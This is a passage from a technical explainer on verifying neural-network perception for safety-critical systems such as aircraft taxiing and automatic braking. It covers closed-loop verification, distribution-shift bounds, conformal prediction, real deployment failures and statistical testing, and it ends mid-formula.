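They attribute the better result in the centre to training data that mostly showed the aircraft on the centreline. For 63% of the images in the "left" band, the network placed the aircraft in the centre, so the controller would not have steered it back. The network rarely made gross errors, confusing left with right in only eight of 7,024 off-centre images. The overall accuracy of 62% is still a poor guide to safety, because the network's errors determine how often the aircraft is in each band.

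The most direct way to include feedback is to simulate whole journeys. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran TaxiNet more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, with random starting positions, weather and times of day. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The runs began up to 8 m off the centreline and up to 30° off course, so these figures are not accident rates.

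When Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates, every failed run they repeated met the requirement. They traced many of the network's errors to dim early-morning light and to a crossing where another runway hid the first one's markings. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow caused swings in performance, which disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. After they retrained the network on an equally large but more varied set of images, 82% of runs met the requirement and 3.9% left the runway. With more evenly spread training conditions, these figures were 83% and 0.6%, but the network still failed at the runway crossing.

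### A table of probabilities in place of the network

Simulations take time and cover only the runs that engineers try. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead replace the camera and network with a table of how often the network gives each estimate for each true position. For example, when the aircraft is in the centre, the table gives probabilities of 0.842 for "centre", 0.148 for "right" and 0.010 for "left". They combine the table with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement to form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. A model checker can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps this took less than a tenth of a second, and the time does not depend on the size of the network.

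The table's entries are estimates from data. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to carry this uncertainty through to the final probability, but in two hours of computing they got no further than four steps. They also assume that the images are independent samples from a distribution that never changes. At each step the chain draws a new estimate that depends on the last one only through the aircraft's position, so the model cannot represent a shadow that misleads the network for ten seconds.

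In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a separate table for each kind of lighting and calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each. The aircraft starts on the centreline and heading straight with a probability of at least 90%.

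| First stretch | Second stretch | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

In the pooled rows, the lighting is redrawn at every step, so it can switch between bright and dark unrealistically fast. An operator with equal numbers of all-bright and all-dark journeys would see an average of 29%, close to the pooled figure. But the pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright journey and only slightly more than half the true value for a dark one. The order of bright and dark stretches also matters, perhaps because a dark first stretch leaves the aircraft badly positioned for the second.

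Watson and colleagues also give a rule for journeys whose conditions nobody knows in advance. Suppose that, under each listed condition, a stretch that starts in any acceptable state causes an error with probability at most ε and otherwise ends in an acceptable state. Then k stretches, with the conditions in any order, cause an error with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ten stretches with ε = 0.01, the limit is 9.6%. The rule doesn't cover conditions missing from the list, such as snow.

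### Proofs about the whole loop

A probability table describes how often the network errs, but a closed-loop proof has to cover every image the system could receive. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there is no established way to describe that set for the real world. Researchers therefore train a second network, a generator, to produce the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a small version of TaxiNet that reads images of 8 by 16 pixels. The generator creates each image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation. The generator and TaxiNet together form a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

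The proof divides all positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, a verifier computes the range of steering commands that the joined network can give. The equations of motion determine which cells the aircraft could reach next under those commands. If no sequence of cells leads off the runway, the aircraft stays on it. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft in their system stays on the runway and moves close to the centreline within a few seconds.

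Their proof applies only to images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and those images could easily lack a feature such as the crossing where Fremont and colleagues saw failures. *SAVER* (2024) tested the same taxiing task with random noise added to every pixel. When the aircraft started 5 m off the centreline, its probability of getting within 1 m of the line over the next 100 m was below 90%. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns a different requirement and images without such noise.

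For a camera-guided landing, *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) turns the question about the whole loop into several robustness queries that ordinary network verifiers can answer. Such robustness proofs directly support a claim about the system because the engineers derive the set of images from the aircraft's possible states instead of choosing a radius ε.

The newest results come from *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which studies a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. The paper divides the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using an existing generator of greyscale images, it proves 6,536 cells safe and finds a failing run in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. A failing run is not always caused by the network,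 because a car that starts close to the obstacle at high speed may be unable to stop in time however hard it brakes.

For colour images they built a new generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. The extra inputs of earlier generators had no physical meaning. In 550 hours on a graphics processor, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and had yet to analyse nearly all of the remaining 1,825. These results are for a fairly simple perception network. A larger one estimated distances more than twice as accurately, but in ten hours they could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 for the simple one. Makers may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one they can verify.

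Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely the generated images match frames from a driving simulator. On a common scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the colour generator scored 0.82 and its predecessor 0.49. There is no proof that either generator's images match those from a real camera.

### Contracts between the parts

All these methods analyse the complete loop, so engineers must repeat the analysis if the network changes. Assume-guarantee contracts let them check the parts separately. Each contract is a pair (A, G), stating that a part delivers the result G if its inputs and surroundings meet the condition A. For the braking car, the contracts could require the perception software to report distance to within 10 cm in clear weather, the control software to apply full braking whenever the reported distance is too short, and the brakes to achieve a minimum deceleration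 at full braking. If these guarantees together imply that the car stops in time, engineers can replace the network and recheck only the perception contract.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) works out such a contract for TaxiNet from the top down. The method leaves out the network, allows its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and then derives the conditions they must meet for the aircraft to stay near the centreline. Engineers can check any version of the network against these conditions.

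A contract holds whenever its condition A is false, whatever the part does. The 10 cm contract is technically satisfied in a snowstorm, even if the car detects nothing. Watson and colleagues add that ordinary contracts cannot quantify safety when a part violates its guarantee, and a neural network will sometimes violate any useful guarantee.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) therefore attaches a probability and a confidence level to each contract. The evidence may be a formal proof, a set of simulated runs or an assumption that the user enters. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Unlike multiplying the miss rates for the backup sensor, this bound is valid even if the parts fail in the same conditions. However, the tool multiplies the confidence levels, which assumes that the pieces of evidence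 were produced independently.

The first case study is a simplified emergency braking system that must keep its distance from the car ahead. It takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong. Vin and colleagues proved this formally. The proof covers 35% of the simulated situations, so they could use all eight hours of testing time on the other 65%.

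In this way they showed that perception is accurate in at least 95.59% of runs, and they assumed that the brakes work as promised in at least 99%. Together these give a lower limit of 94.59% for the whole system, at 99.8% confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, the same eight hours of testing gave a lower limit of 91.55%. Even the higher figure allows a failure in one run out of 18, so the result demonstrates the method but would not justify putting the car on the road.

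The published test logs also give reason to doubt the comparison. Both analyses used the same simulated scenarios. Without the guarantees, perception failed in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. With them, it failed in 197 of 5,519, or 3.6%, counting the runs covered by the proof as successes. If the simulated sensors met their guarantees, the two rates should be about equal, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. One possible explanation is that the simulated sensors sometimes violate the guarantees that the argument assumes. The difference in failure rates accounts for about 2.5 of the three percentage points gained. The rest comes from the larger number of runs, which makes the estimate more precise.

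In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind and must not come too close to the wall or the ground. Vin and colleagues assumed accurate position estimates given good satellite reception and light wind, and predictable responses to commands in moderate wind. These conditions held in 53% of the simulated situations. The drone never failed a test, so the result depends only on the number of runs counted. Testing alone gave 1,752 successful runs in eight hours, which supports a lower limit of 99.61% on the probability of success, at 99.9% confidence. The combined method counted 1,738 tested runs and 1,980 covered by the proof, which raised the limit to 99.81%. Writing the braking system's formal proofs by hand took a long time. For the drone, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes, and a proof checker confirmed them.

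Both case studies take their environment from a Scenic program, and its assumed frequencies of rain, narrow cars and strong wind help determine the shares of 35% and 53%. In a rainier town, the laser's guarantee would cover fewer situations, so the limit of 94.59% might not hold. The simulator determines how the car and drone respond. Vin and colleagues say their test results are sound for the simulated system, and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

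## How wrong can the claim be when real inputs differ from the assumed ones?

The estimate of one missed pedestrian in 3,040 assumes that 80% of encounters happen by day, 19.9% at night and 0.1% in fog. Suppose the makers of the braking car sell it mainly on a foggy coast, where the real mix is 78% day, 20% night and 2% fog. If the network's miss rate in each condition stays the same, the failure probability under the real distribution Q is

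λ_Q = 0.78 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001278

The miss rate is now one in 782 encounters, almost four times the 0.000329 calculated under the assumed distribution P. Only 2% of encounters have moved from one condition to another, but fog now causes 78% of the misses.

The makers can do this calculation only if they know the new mix of inputs and nothing else has changed. Often they know neither the new mix nor what else has changed.

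### What can change

| Change | Example for the braking car | What the old test results still show |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of known conditions | 2% of encounters happen in fog instead of 0.1% | The miss rate in each condition |
| Appearance | Coastal fog is denser than the fog in the test images | The miss rates in the other conditions |
| Correct answer for the same input | The car must now brake for people on electric scooters, whom the labels counted as vehicles | The miss rate for everyone else |
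| Support gap | It snows, and the test images contain no snow | Nothing about snow |

Researchers usually classify shifts by which probabilities change. Let x be the input and y the correct answer. In covariate shift, the distribution of x changes, but the correct answer for each x, or the probabilities of its possible answers, stay the same. In label shift, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the frequencies of the answers change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. For example, the car might encounter more pedestrians at a seaside resort in summer, but they would look like those in the test images. In concept shift, the relation between x and y changes, as with the scooters.

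An engineer cannot tell from these terms whether old test results are still usable. More frequent fog, denser fog and the first snow are all covariate shift, but the makers still have a miss rate for every condition only if the change is more frequent fog.

For models trained on data from across the internet, even the support gap is hard to define. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most makers of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, do not disclose their training data. Outsiders therefore cannot establish which kinds of object such a model has never seen. Lin and colleagues instead look for familiar objects that play a minor part in a scene or have an unusual form.

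Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Available Guardrails* how much the kind of shift matters for repairs. They studied systems that answer only when confident enough, with a target of at least 90% correct answers. In one test of a system that sorts users' requests, the share of requests outside its scope rose sharply to 30%, and only 75.3% of its answers were correct. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

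In another test, the mix of requests stayed the same, but the chance that an answer was correct changed. Reweighting could not help because each request was as common as before. At a shift severity of 5%, recalibrating with newly labelled data brought the share of correct answers back up to 91.3%, but roughly halved the share of requests answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

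### A bound from the total variation distance

Makers who don't know Q may still know that it cannot be far from P. They can then calculate an upper bound on λ_Q. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the two distributions, and let e(x) again be 1 where the network errs and 0 elsewhere. If the correct answers have not changed, e is the same function under both distributions, so

λ_Q − λ_P = ∫ e(x) · (q(x) − p(x)) dx

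Only inputs that have become more common add to this integral. Since e(x) is at most 1, the integral cannot exceed the total probability that these inputs have gained. That total is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx, which is the share of probability that must move to turn P into Q. Therefore

λ_Q ≤ λ_P + TV(P, Q)

For the braking car, the distance is ½ × (0.02 + 0.001 + 0.019) = 0.02, so the bound is 0.0203. This is about 16 times the true value of 0.001278, because the bound has to cover the case where the network errs on every input that has become more common, while the network misses only 5% of pedestrians in fog.

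If the makers trust their miss rates for each condition, they can multiply the distance by the gap between the highest and lowest rate, 0.05 − 0.0001. The bound falls to 0.00133, just above the true value. But the 5% miss rate may not hold in denser fog.

The bound is too loose for rare failures because it adds the whole distance to λ_P, however small λ_P is. The makers' target for the network was 0.00009. If the distance were 0.0001, or one encounter in 10,000, the bound would exceed that target even for a network that never errs under P. Distances this small are also impractical to measure. To estimate the share of foggy encounters with a standard error of 0.00004, the makers would need about 625,000 encounters, which would take more than 62 million hours of driving at one encounter per 100 hours.

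Other common distances are no better at limiting rare events. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves this for the Wasserstein distance, explained below, and for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of q/p. The proof takes a simple distribution and moves two draws in every N far into its tail. When N is one million, the value that only one draw in a million exceeds can rise from 13.8 to at least 23.8, while both distances stay below 0.00005. Engineers who see such a small distance could easily conclude that nothing important has changed.

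### A bound from the largest ratio

To get a bound that shrinks along with λ_P, the makers can compare the two distributions by division instead of subtraction:

λ_Q = ∫ e(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · p(x) dx ≤ r · λ_P

where r is the largest value of q(x)/p(x). No input has become more than r times as common, so errors cannot have become more than r times as common either. In the braking example, the ratios are 0.975 for day, 1.005 for night and 20 for fog. With r = 20, the bound is 20 × 0.000329 = 0.0066, about a third of the total variation bound. A network with a tenth of the misses would have a tenth of the bound.

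The ratio bound is still five times the true value because it multiplies all misses by 20, when only the misses in fog, which made up 15% of the total under P, have become that much more common.

Estimating r is difficult because the largest ratio usually belongs to a rare condition. A log of 10,000 encounters under P contains about ten in fog, and changing that count by one standard error in either direction moves the estimate of r to about 15 or 29. A log of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of containing no fog at all, in which case the estimate of r is infinite. Broad categories can also hide large ratios. If fog is mostly thin under P but mostly thick on the coast, the ratio for thick fog may be several hundred, even though the ratio for fog as a whole is 20.

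Under a support gap, r really is infinite. If one encounter in 1,000 happens in snow and P gives snow a probability of zero, q/p means dividing by zero, and no finite multiple of λ_P limits λ_Q. This is reasonable, because a network can have a perfect record under P and miss everybody in snow. The makers can still treat the gap separately. If s is the share of encounters that P excludes, and r the largest ratio among the rest, then

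λ_Q ≤ r · λ_P + s

With s = 0.001, the bound rises from 0.0066 to 0.0076. The value of s has to come from a source other than the old data, which contain no snow.

### A bound from the Wasserstein distance

Neither of these bounds depends on how similar two images are. Suppose the makers fit a new lens that alters every image slightly. If the old camera could not have produced any of these exact images, the total variation distance is 1 and the ratio is infinite, even though the network may work as well as before.

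The Wasserstein distance W₁ measures how far the images have moved. It is the smallest average distance by which images must change to turn P into Q. To use it, engineers need an error measure g that satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that g changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. They can then pair each image from Q with one from P. Within a pair, g differs by at most L times the distance, so on average

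E_Q[g] ≤ E_P[g] + L · W₁(P, Q)

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* derives a bound of this form. Its L is the product of a limit on how fast the network's output changes with its input, which verifiers can calculate, and a limit on how fast the loss changes with the output. The indicator e(x) does not satisfy the condition because it jumps from 0 to 1 where the network changes its answer, so engineers have to replace it with a loss that rises gradually and is never smaller than e.

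The bound holds only if the two inputs in each pair also have the same correct answer, which the published proof assumes but does not state. For example, a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image never changes its output, so L is zero and the bound implies that no shift can increase its error rate. But if P contains only empty roads and Q only roads with pedestrians, the network's error rate rises from 0 to 1.

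Under that condition, robustness certificates give a bound without any L. Let c be the certified accuracy at radius ε, measured on images from P. After the shift, the network can err only on an image whose partner had no certificate or that has moved by more than ε. If the average movement is W₁, at most a share W₁/ε of images can have moved that far. So

λ_Q ≤ (1 − c) + W₁(P, Q)/ε

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, find a penalty with the same structure for a different problem. They use recorded runs to estimate which states a machine can reach, allowing each run to deviate by up to a fixed radius. If the distribution of runs shifts, their guarantee weakens by a term that depends on the size of the shift, measured as a Wasserstein distance, divided by that radius. Kumar (2022), in *Certifying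 Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, uses random changes to the input to certify accuracy under shifts in colour, hue, brightness and saturation.

The bound suits small changes to many images. If the new lens moves each image by 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is 2/255, the penalty is 0.064. If no image moves by more than ε, there is no penalty. The bound is useless for fog, which changes a few images a lot. If 1.9% of images turn foggy and each moves by 0.6, W₁ is at least 0.0114 and the penalty is at least 1.45, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1. The term 1 − c is also large, at 0.4 before any shift for the CIFAR-10 network with 60% certified accuracy.

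### What happens to conformal prediction

Some engineers let a model give several possible answers when it is unsure. Conformal prediction chooses the set of answers so that it contains the correct one with a promised probability. The makers of the braking car could keep 999 labelled images out of training as a calibration set. For each image, they score the correct answer, with a higher score when the network gave that answer a lower probability. For a promise of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. The set for a new image contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. The car brakes unless the only answer in the set is "no pedestrian".

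The guarantee holds without any knowledge of the network or of P, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new image and the 999 old ones is equally probable. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900.

This 90% is an average over all conditions. Because fog makes up only 0.1% of encounters under P, the guarantee could still hold if the sets were wrong every time in fog. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems*, give the distribution of the true probability for a single calibration set. With 999 images, it usually lies between about 88% and 92%. For an error rate as low as 0.00009, the makers would need more than 11,000 calibration images before the method could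 exclude any answer.

A shift breaks exchangeability. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the guaranteed probability can then fall by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, but estimating that distance is impractical without knowing the densities. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) improves on this bound by comparing the distributions of prediction errors instead of the original data. Each error is a single number, and the distribution of errors may hardly change even when every image changes.

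Total variation can still be too strict a measure for such numbers. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. In one of its examples, the total variation bound gives no guarantee, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still allows a 90% guarantee.

If the makers know the ratio q/p, they can restore the guarantee. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration score by the ratio for its input before finding the threshold. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a model on a quarter of the data, calibrated it on another quarter, and created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights.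 Ordinary conformal prediction, set to 90%, was correct for 90.2% of the unshifted test points but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. With the true weights, accuracy on the shifted points rose to 90.8%, though it varied more between splits.

The repair requires every input that occurs under Q to be possible under P, so it fails under a support gap. Even when a condition is possible under P, the sets can be uninformative if it is rare there. The simplest example in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) has two groups whose frequencies change, much like day and fog. In the braking example, a new foggy image has a weight of 20 and the 999 calibration images have a total weight of about 1,000, so the foggy image has about 2% of the total. If the makers want an error rate of 1%, which is smaller than that share, the method has to include both answers, so the car brakes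 at every foggy image.

Reweighting also makes estimates less precise, and a common rule for the effective sample size can understate this loss. The rule, quoted by Tibshirani and colleagues, is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each data point. For 10,000 encounters from P reweighted to Q, it gives about 7,300. But the estimate of λ_Q depends mainly on the ten encounters in fog, and its standard error is 0.0014, which is larger than λ_Q itself and more than three times what 7,300 encounters drawn from Q would give. The rule misses this because it measures only how uneven the weights are, which does not depend on where the errors occur.

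A controller can itself cause a distribution shift. Tabbara and colleagues studied a system that switches to a cautious controller when a learned estimate of safety falls too low. They used conformal prediction to choose the switching threshold, but the new threshold changes which situations the system gets into, so the calibration data no longer match those situations. They therefore calibrated again, on complete runs of the final system.

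Guarantees of this kind can fail when conditions go only slightly outside the calibrated range. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) describes robots that decline to act when no available action seems safe enough, with a limit of 5% on violations. In four tests with different tasks or settings within the range, the median violation rate was between 2.7% and 4.4%. When a parameter went from its calibrated maximum of about 0.20 to 0.21, the rate rose to 5.4%, and it reached 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. At 0.25 the robots also acted more often than under normal conditions, so operators could not have detected the problem by watching for more refusals.

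### Rebuilt test sets

The bounds describe the worst that a shift of a given size could do. To measure how ordinary shifts affect real networks, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched the same photo website for pictures uploaded in a similar period and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions. If they had reproduced the original distribution, accuracy should have changed by about one percentage point at most.

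Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on new ImageNet test images and by 3 to 15 on new CIFAR-10 images. The best ImageNet network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Newer networks lost less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against the explanation that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test images over the years, since newer networks had had more opportunity for such tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest pictures from their collection.

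For a safety claim, the error rate matters more than the accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network lost only 2.9 points of accuracy, the smallest drop in the published comparison, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. An older method lost 12.5 points, but its error rate did not quite double. A very accurate network can therefore lose little accuracy and still exceed its estimated failure probability by a large factor.

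In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether networks that resist artificial changes to images also do better on natural ones. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including noise, blur, simulated weather and adversarial attacks limited to small perturbations. Their seven natural shifts used only unmodified images, such as those in the rebuilt ImageNet test set and neighbouring video frames.

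More accurate models usually also do better on shifted data, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from accuracy. They fitted a curve that uses a standard model's accuracy before a shift to predict its accuracy afterward. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which its accuracy after the shift exceeds this prediction. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, effective robustness had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions, and of −0.05 with robustness to attacks.

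Models trained to resist attacks did do better than predicted on videos, by an average of 6.7 points on one set. But the training lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that those using ResNet-50, a common network design, still scored 8.5 points below a ResNet-50 without the training. Only training on much more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and the benefit was small. In the best case, it reduced the drop on the rebuilt test set from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

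These results cover networks from 2020 or earlier and average over many disturbances. Taori and colleagues note that some individual disturbances, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than others. Still, the correlation of −0.05 is direct evidence against using resistance to small attacks as a substitute for tests on images from the place where the network will be used.

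### Results from 2026

Newer models are more accurate, but they remain sensitive to context. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto other backgrounds, and ranked the backgrounds by how closely image classifiers associate them with the object. All 35 models they tested, including some trained on both images and text, did worse as the background became less related, losing between 9 and 19 points from the closest backgrounds to the most distant. Six representative models also named the object correctly in 13.3% of pictures from which it had been removed.

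The artificial look of pasted objects cannot alone explain the decline, because Bersch and colleagues compared pasted images with one another. The result means that a safety case needs more than familiar objects and familiar backgrounds. A pedestrian on a motorway may be harder to recognise than the same pedestrian at a crossing, even if the training data contain many pedestrians and many motorways.

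*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) searches for plausible images that cause errors. A language model adds details to a short caption, such as placing a dragonfly against a blurred pond, and an image generator draws the result. An object detector checks that the dragonfly is still visible. Of the images that pass, the method keeps the one that is hardest for a ResNet-50, then repeats the process with more details. After up to three rounds, accuracy was about 45% lower for image classifiers and about 23% lower for recent vision-language models answering questions about images.

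These figures show that serious errors exist among plausible scenes, but not how often such scenes occur. Because the method selects images for their difficulty, the figures do not estimate λ_Q for any real place. The same applies to ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The classifiers that Sivakumar and colleagues tested averaged 27.13% accuracy on it.

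*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* provides a more direct test for fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026) added simulated fog to 270,000 images from American roads, trained detectors on them, and tested the detectors on 1,140 real foggy images from another dataset. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Training images | Score in real fog |
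|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.065 |
| Simulated fog, one density | 0.063 |
| Simulated fog, five densities | 0.059 |

Training on simulated fog did not help on the real images, although the detector trained on one density scored 0.319 in simulated fog. People judged the simulation more realistic than an established one in 93% of comparisons, which again suggests that looking realistic to people is not enough. The very low scores cannot be due to fog alone, because the real images also came from a different region and camera. A detector trained only on the small set of real foggy images scored 0.255 on a held-out part of that set. Pre-training on simulated fog improved this score by at most 0.012, and only after Mohamed and Huang increased the learning rate tenfold.

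The makers of the braking car therefore cannot fill in the fog row of their table from simulation alone. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset with three densities of fog, comes with a similar warning to validate any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

### Two medical deployments

The same problem has occurred with medical products in use. Google developed a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, with a sensitivity and specificity above 90% in earlier tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes its use at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses there took the photographs between other duties, often in rooms they could not darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) because their quality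 was too poor to grade. Some patients then had to travel to a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see that part of the photograph was readable.

This change was in the images' appearance, and it led the system's quality check to reject images instead of causing wrong diagnoses. The network may have been as accurate as claimed on the images it accepted. But a screening programme that rejects a fifth of its images delivers less benefit than the laboratory figures suggested.

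The Epic sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals used, calculates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the figure in Michigan was 63%.

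At the alarm threshold Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It also raised alarms for 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. These data don't show how much of the decline came from differences between the patient populations. Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently, so the correct answer for some patients changed as well as the inputs. Reweighting Epic's original data to match Michigan's patients would have corrected for the difference in patients but not for the difference in definitions.

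### Attackers choose the inputs

An attacker looks for inputs that a network gets wrong, whereas weather and patients vary independently of the network's mistakes. If a network misclassifies one in 1,000 random inputs in a perturbation ball, sensor noise will rarely cause an error. But an attacker with a copy of the network can test 5,000 random inputs offline and has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that the network misclassifies. The attacker can then reuse that input in every attack. Attacks that calculate which pixels to change usually need far fewer attempts.

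An attacker picks a Q that contains only errors, so λ_Q is 1 however small λ_P was. In Dong and colleagues' estimate for one handwritten digit, errors made up 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the ball. If an attacker still finds them, the ratio of Q to P on these inputs is more than 10¹⁸, so the ratio bound offers no protection.

The makers also cannot treat a record of past attacks as a fixed profile, because attackers change their methods when a defence appears and can copy a successful attack to every car that runs the same network. They may not need the network itself. Sivakumar and colleagues selected their images using only a ResNet-50, and stronger models with quite different designs also failed on them.

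A claim about attackers therefore has to state what they can do, not how often they do it. Worst-case robustness is such a claim. A proof that covers every change of up to two brightness steps holds whichever one an attacker chooses. The W₁/ε bound also covers an attacker who changes some images a lot and others not at all, provided the average change stays within the limit.

Both claims still rely on P for the original images. If certified accuracy is 60%, an attacker who cannot choose when to attack can succeed on at most 40% of images, but one who can wait will pick an image from that 40%. The makers could rule this out only with a proof for every image the camera could capture, and nobody knows how to specify that set. An attacker can also exceed the two-step limit by wearing a coat with a printed pattern. The makers therefore have to define which patterns and objects an attacker might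 use, and test or verify the network against those.

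## Can operating experience make up for an uncertain input distribution?

The makers of the braking car don't know the real distribution Q, but every journey in ordinary use draws encounters from it. If they count the misses over a few thousand encounters, they can estimate λ_Q directly, without describing the environment or comparing it with P. Fog, low sun and conditions that nobody thought of occur in the record as often as they do on the road, and the record covers the real camera, compiled network and brakes. The makers need a reliable way to count misses, since a miss that causes no accident can go unnoticed. They also need a very large number of encounters to learn about rare failures, and even more to learn about failures in rare conditions.

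### Encounters without a miss

Suppose the network misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the miss rate is below p, the makers choose n so large that a network with miss rate p would have a chance of at most 1 − C of passing:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p and 95% confidence, n is about 3/p. Establishing a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 encounters, or about 300,000 hours of driving at one encounter per 100 hours. The makers' target of 0.00009 takes about 33,300 encounters, or 3.3 million hours.

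A network that is good enough can also fail the test. With the λ of 0.000329 calculated earlier, the braking car has a 37% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss. After one miss, the makers would need about 4,740 encounters in total to make the same claim.

Suppose the makers are lucky and record 2,995 encounters without a miss. Only about three of these were in fog. From three detections out of three, they can conclude at 95% confidence only that the miss rate in fog is below 63%. If it were 60%, the overall rate under P would still be 0.00088, within the bound of 1 in 1,000. On the foggy coast, where 2% of encounters are in fog, the same car would miss one pedestrian in 81. To show that the car misses fewer than 5% in fog, the makers would need 59 foggy encounters without a miss, which would take about 59,000 encounters in total.

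Tabbara and colleagues use a more general form of the calculation to certify a finished control system. They start it N times from random states, count the k runs that end in a failure, and give the probability of a safe run the distribution

Beta(N − k, k + 1)

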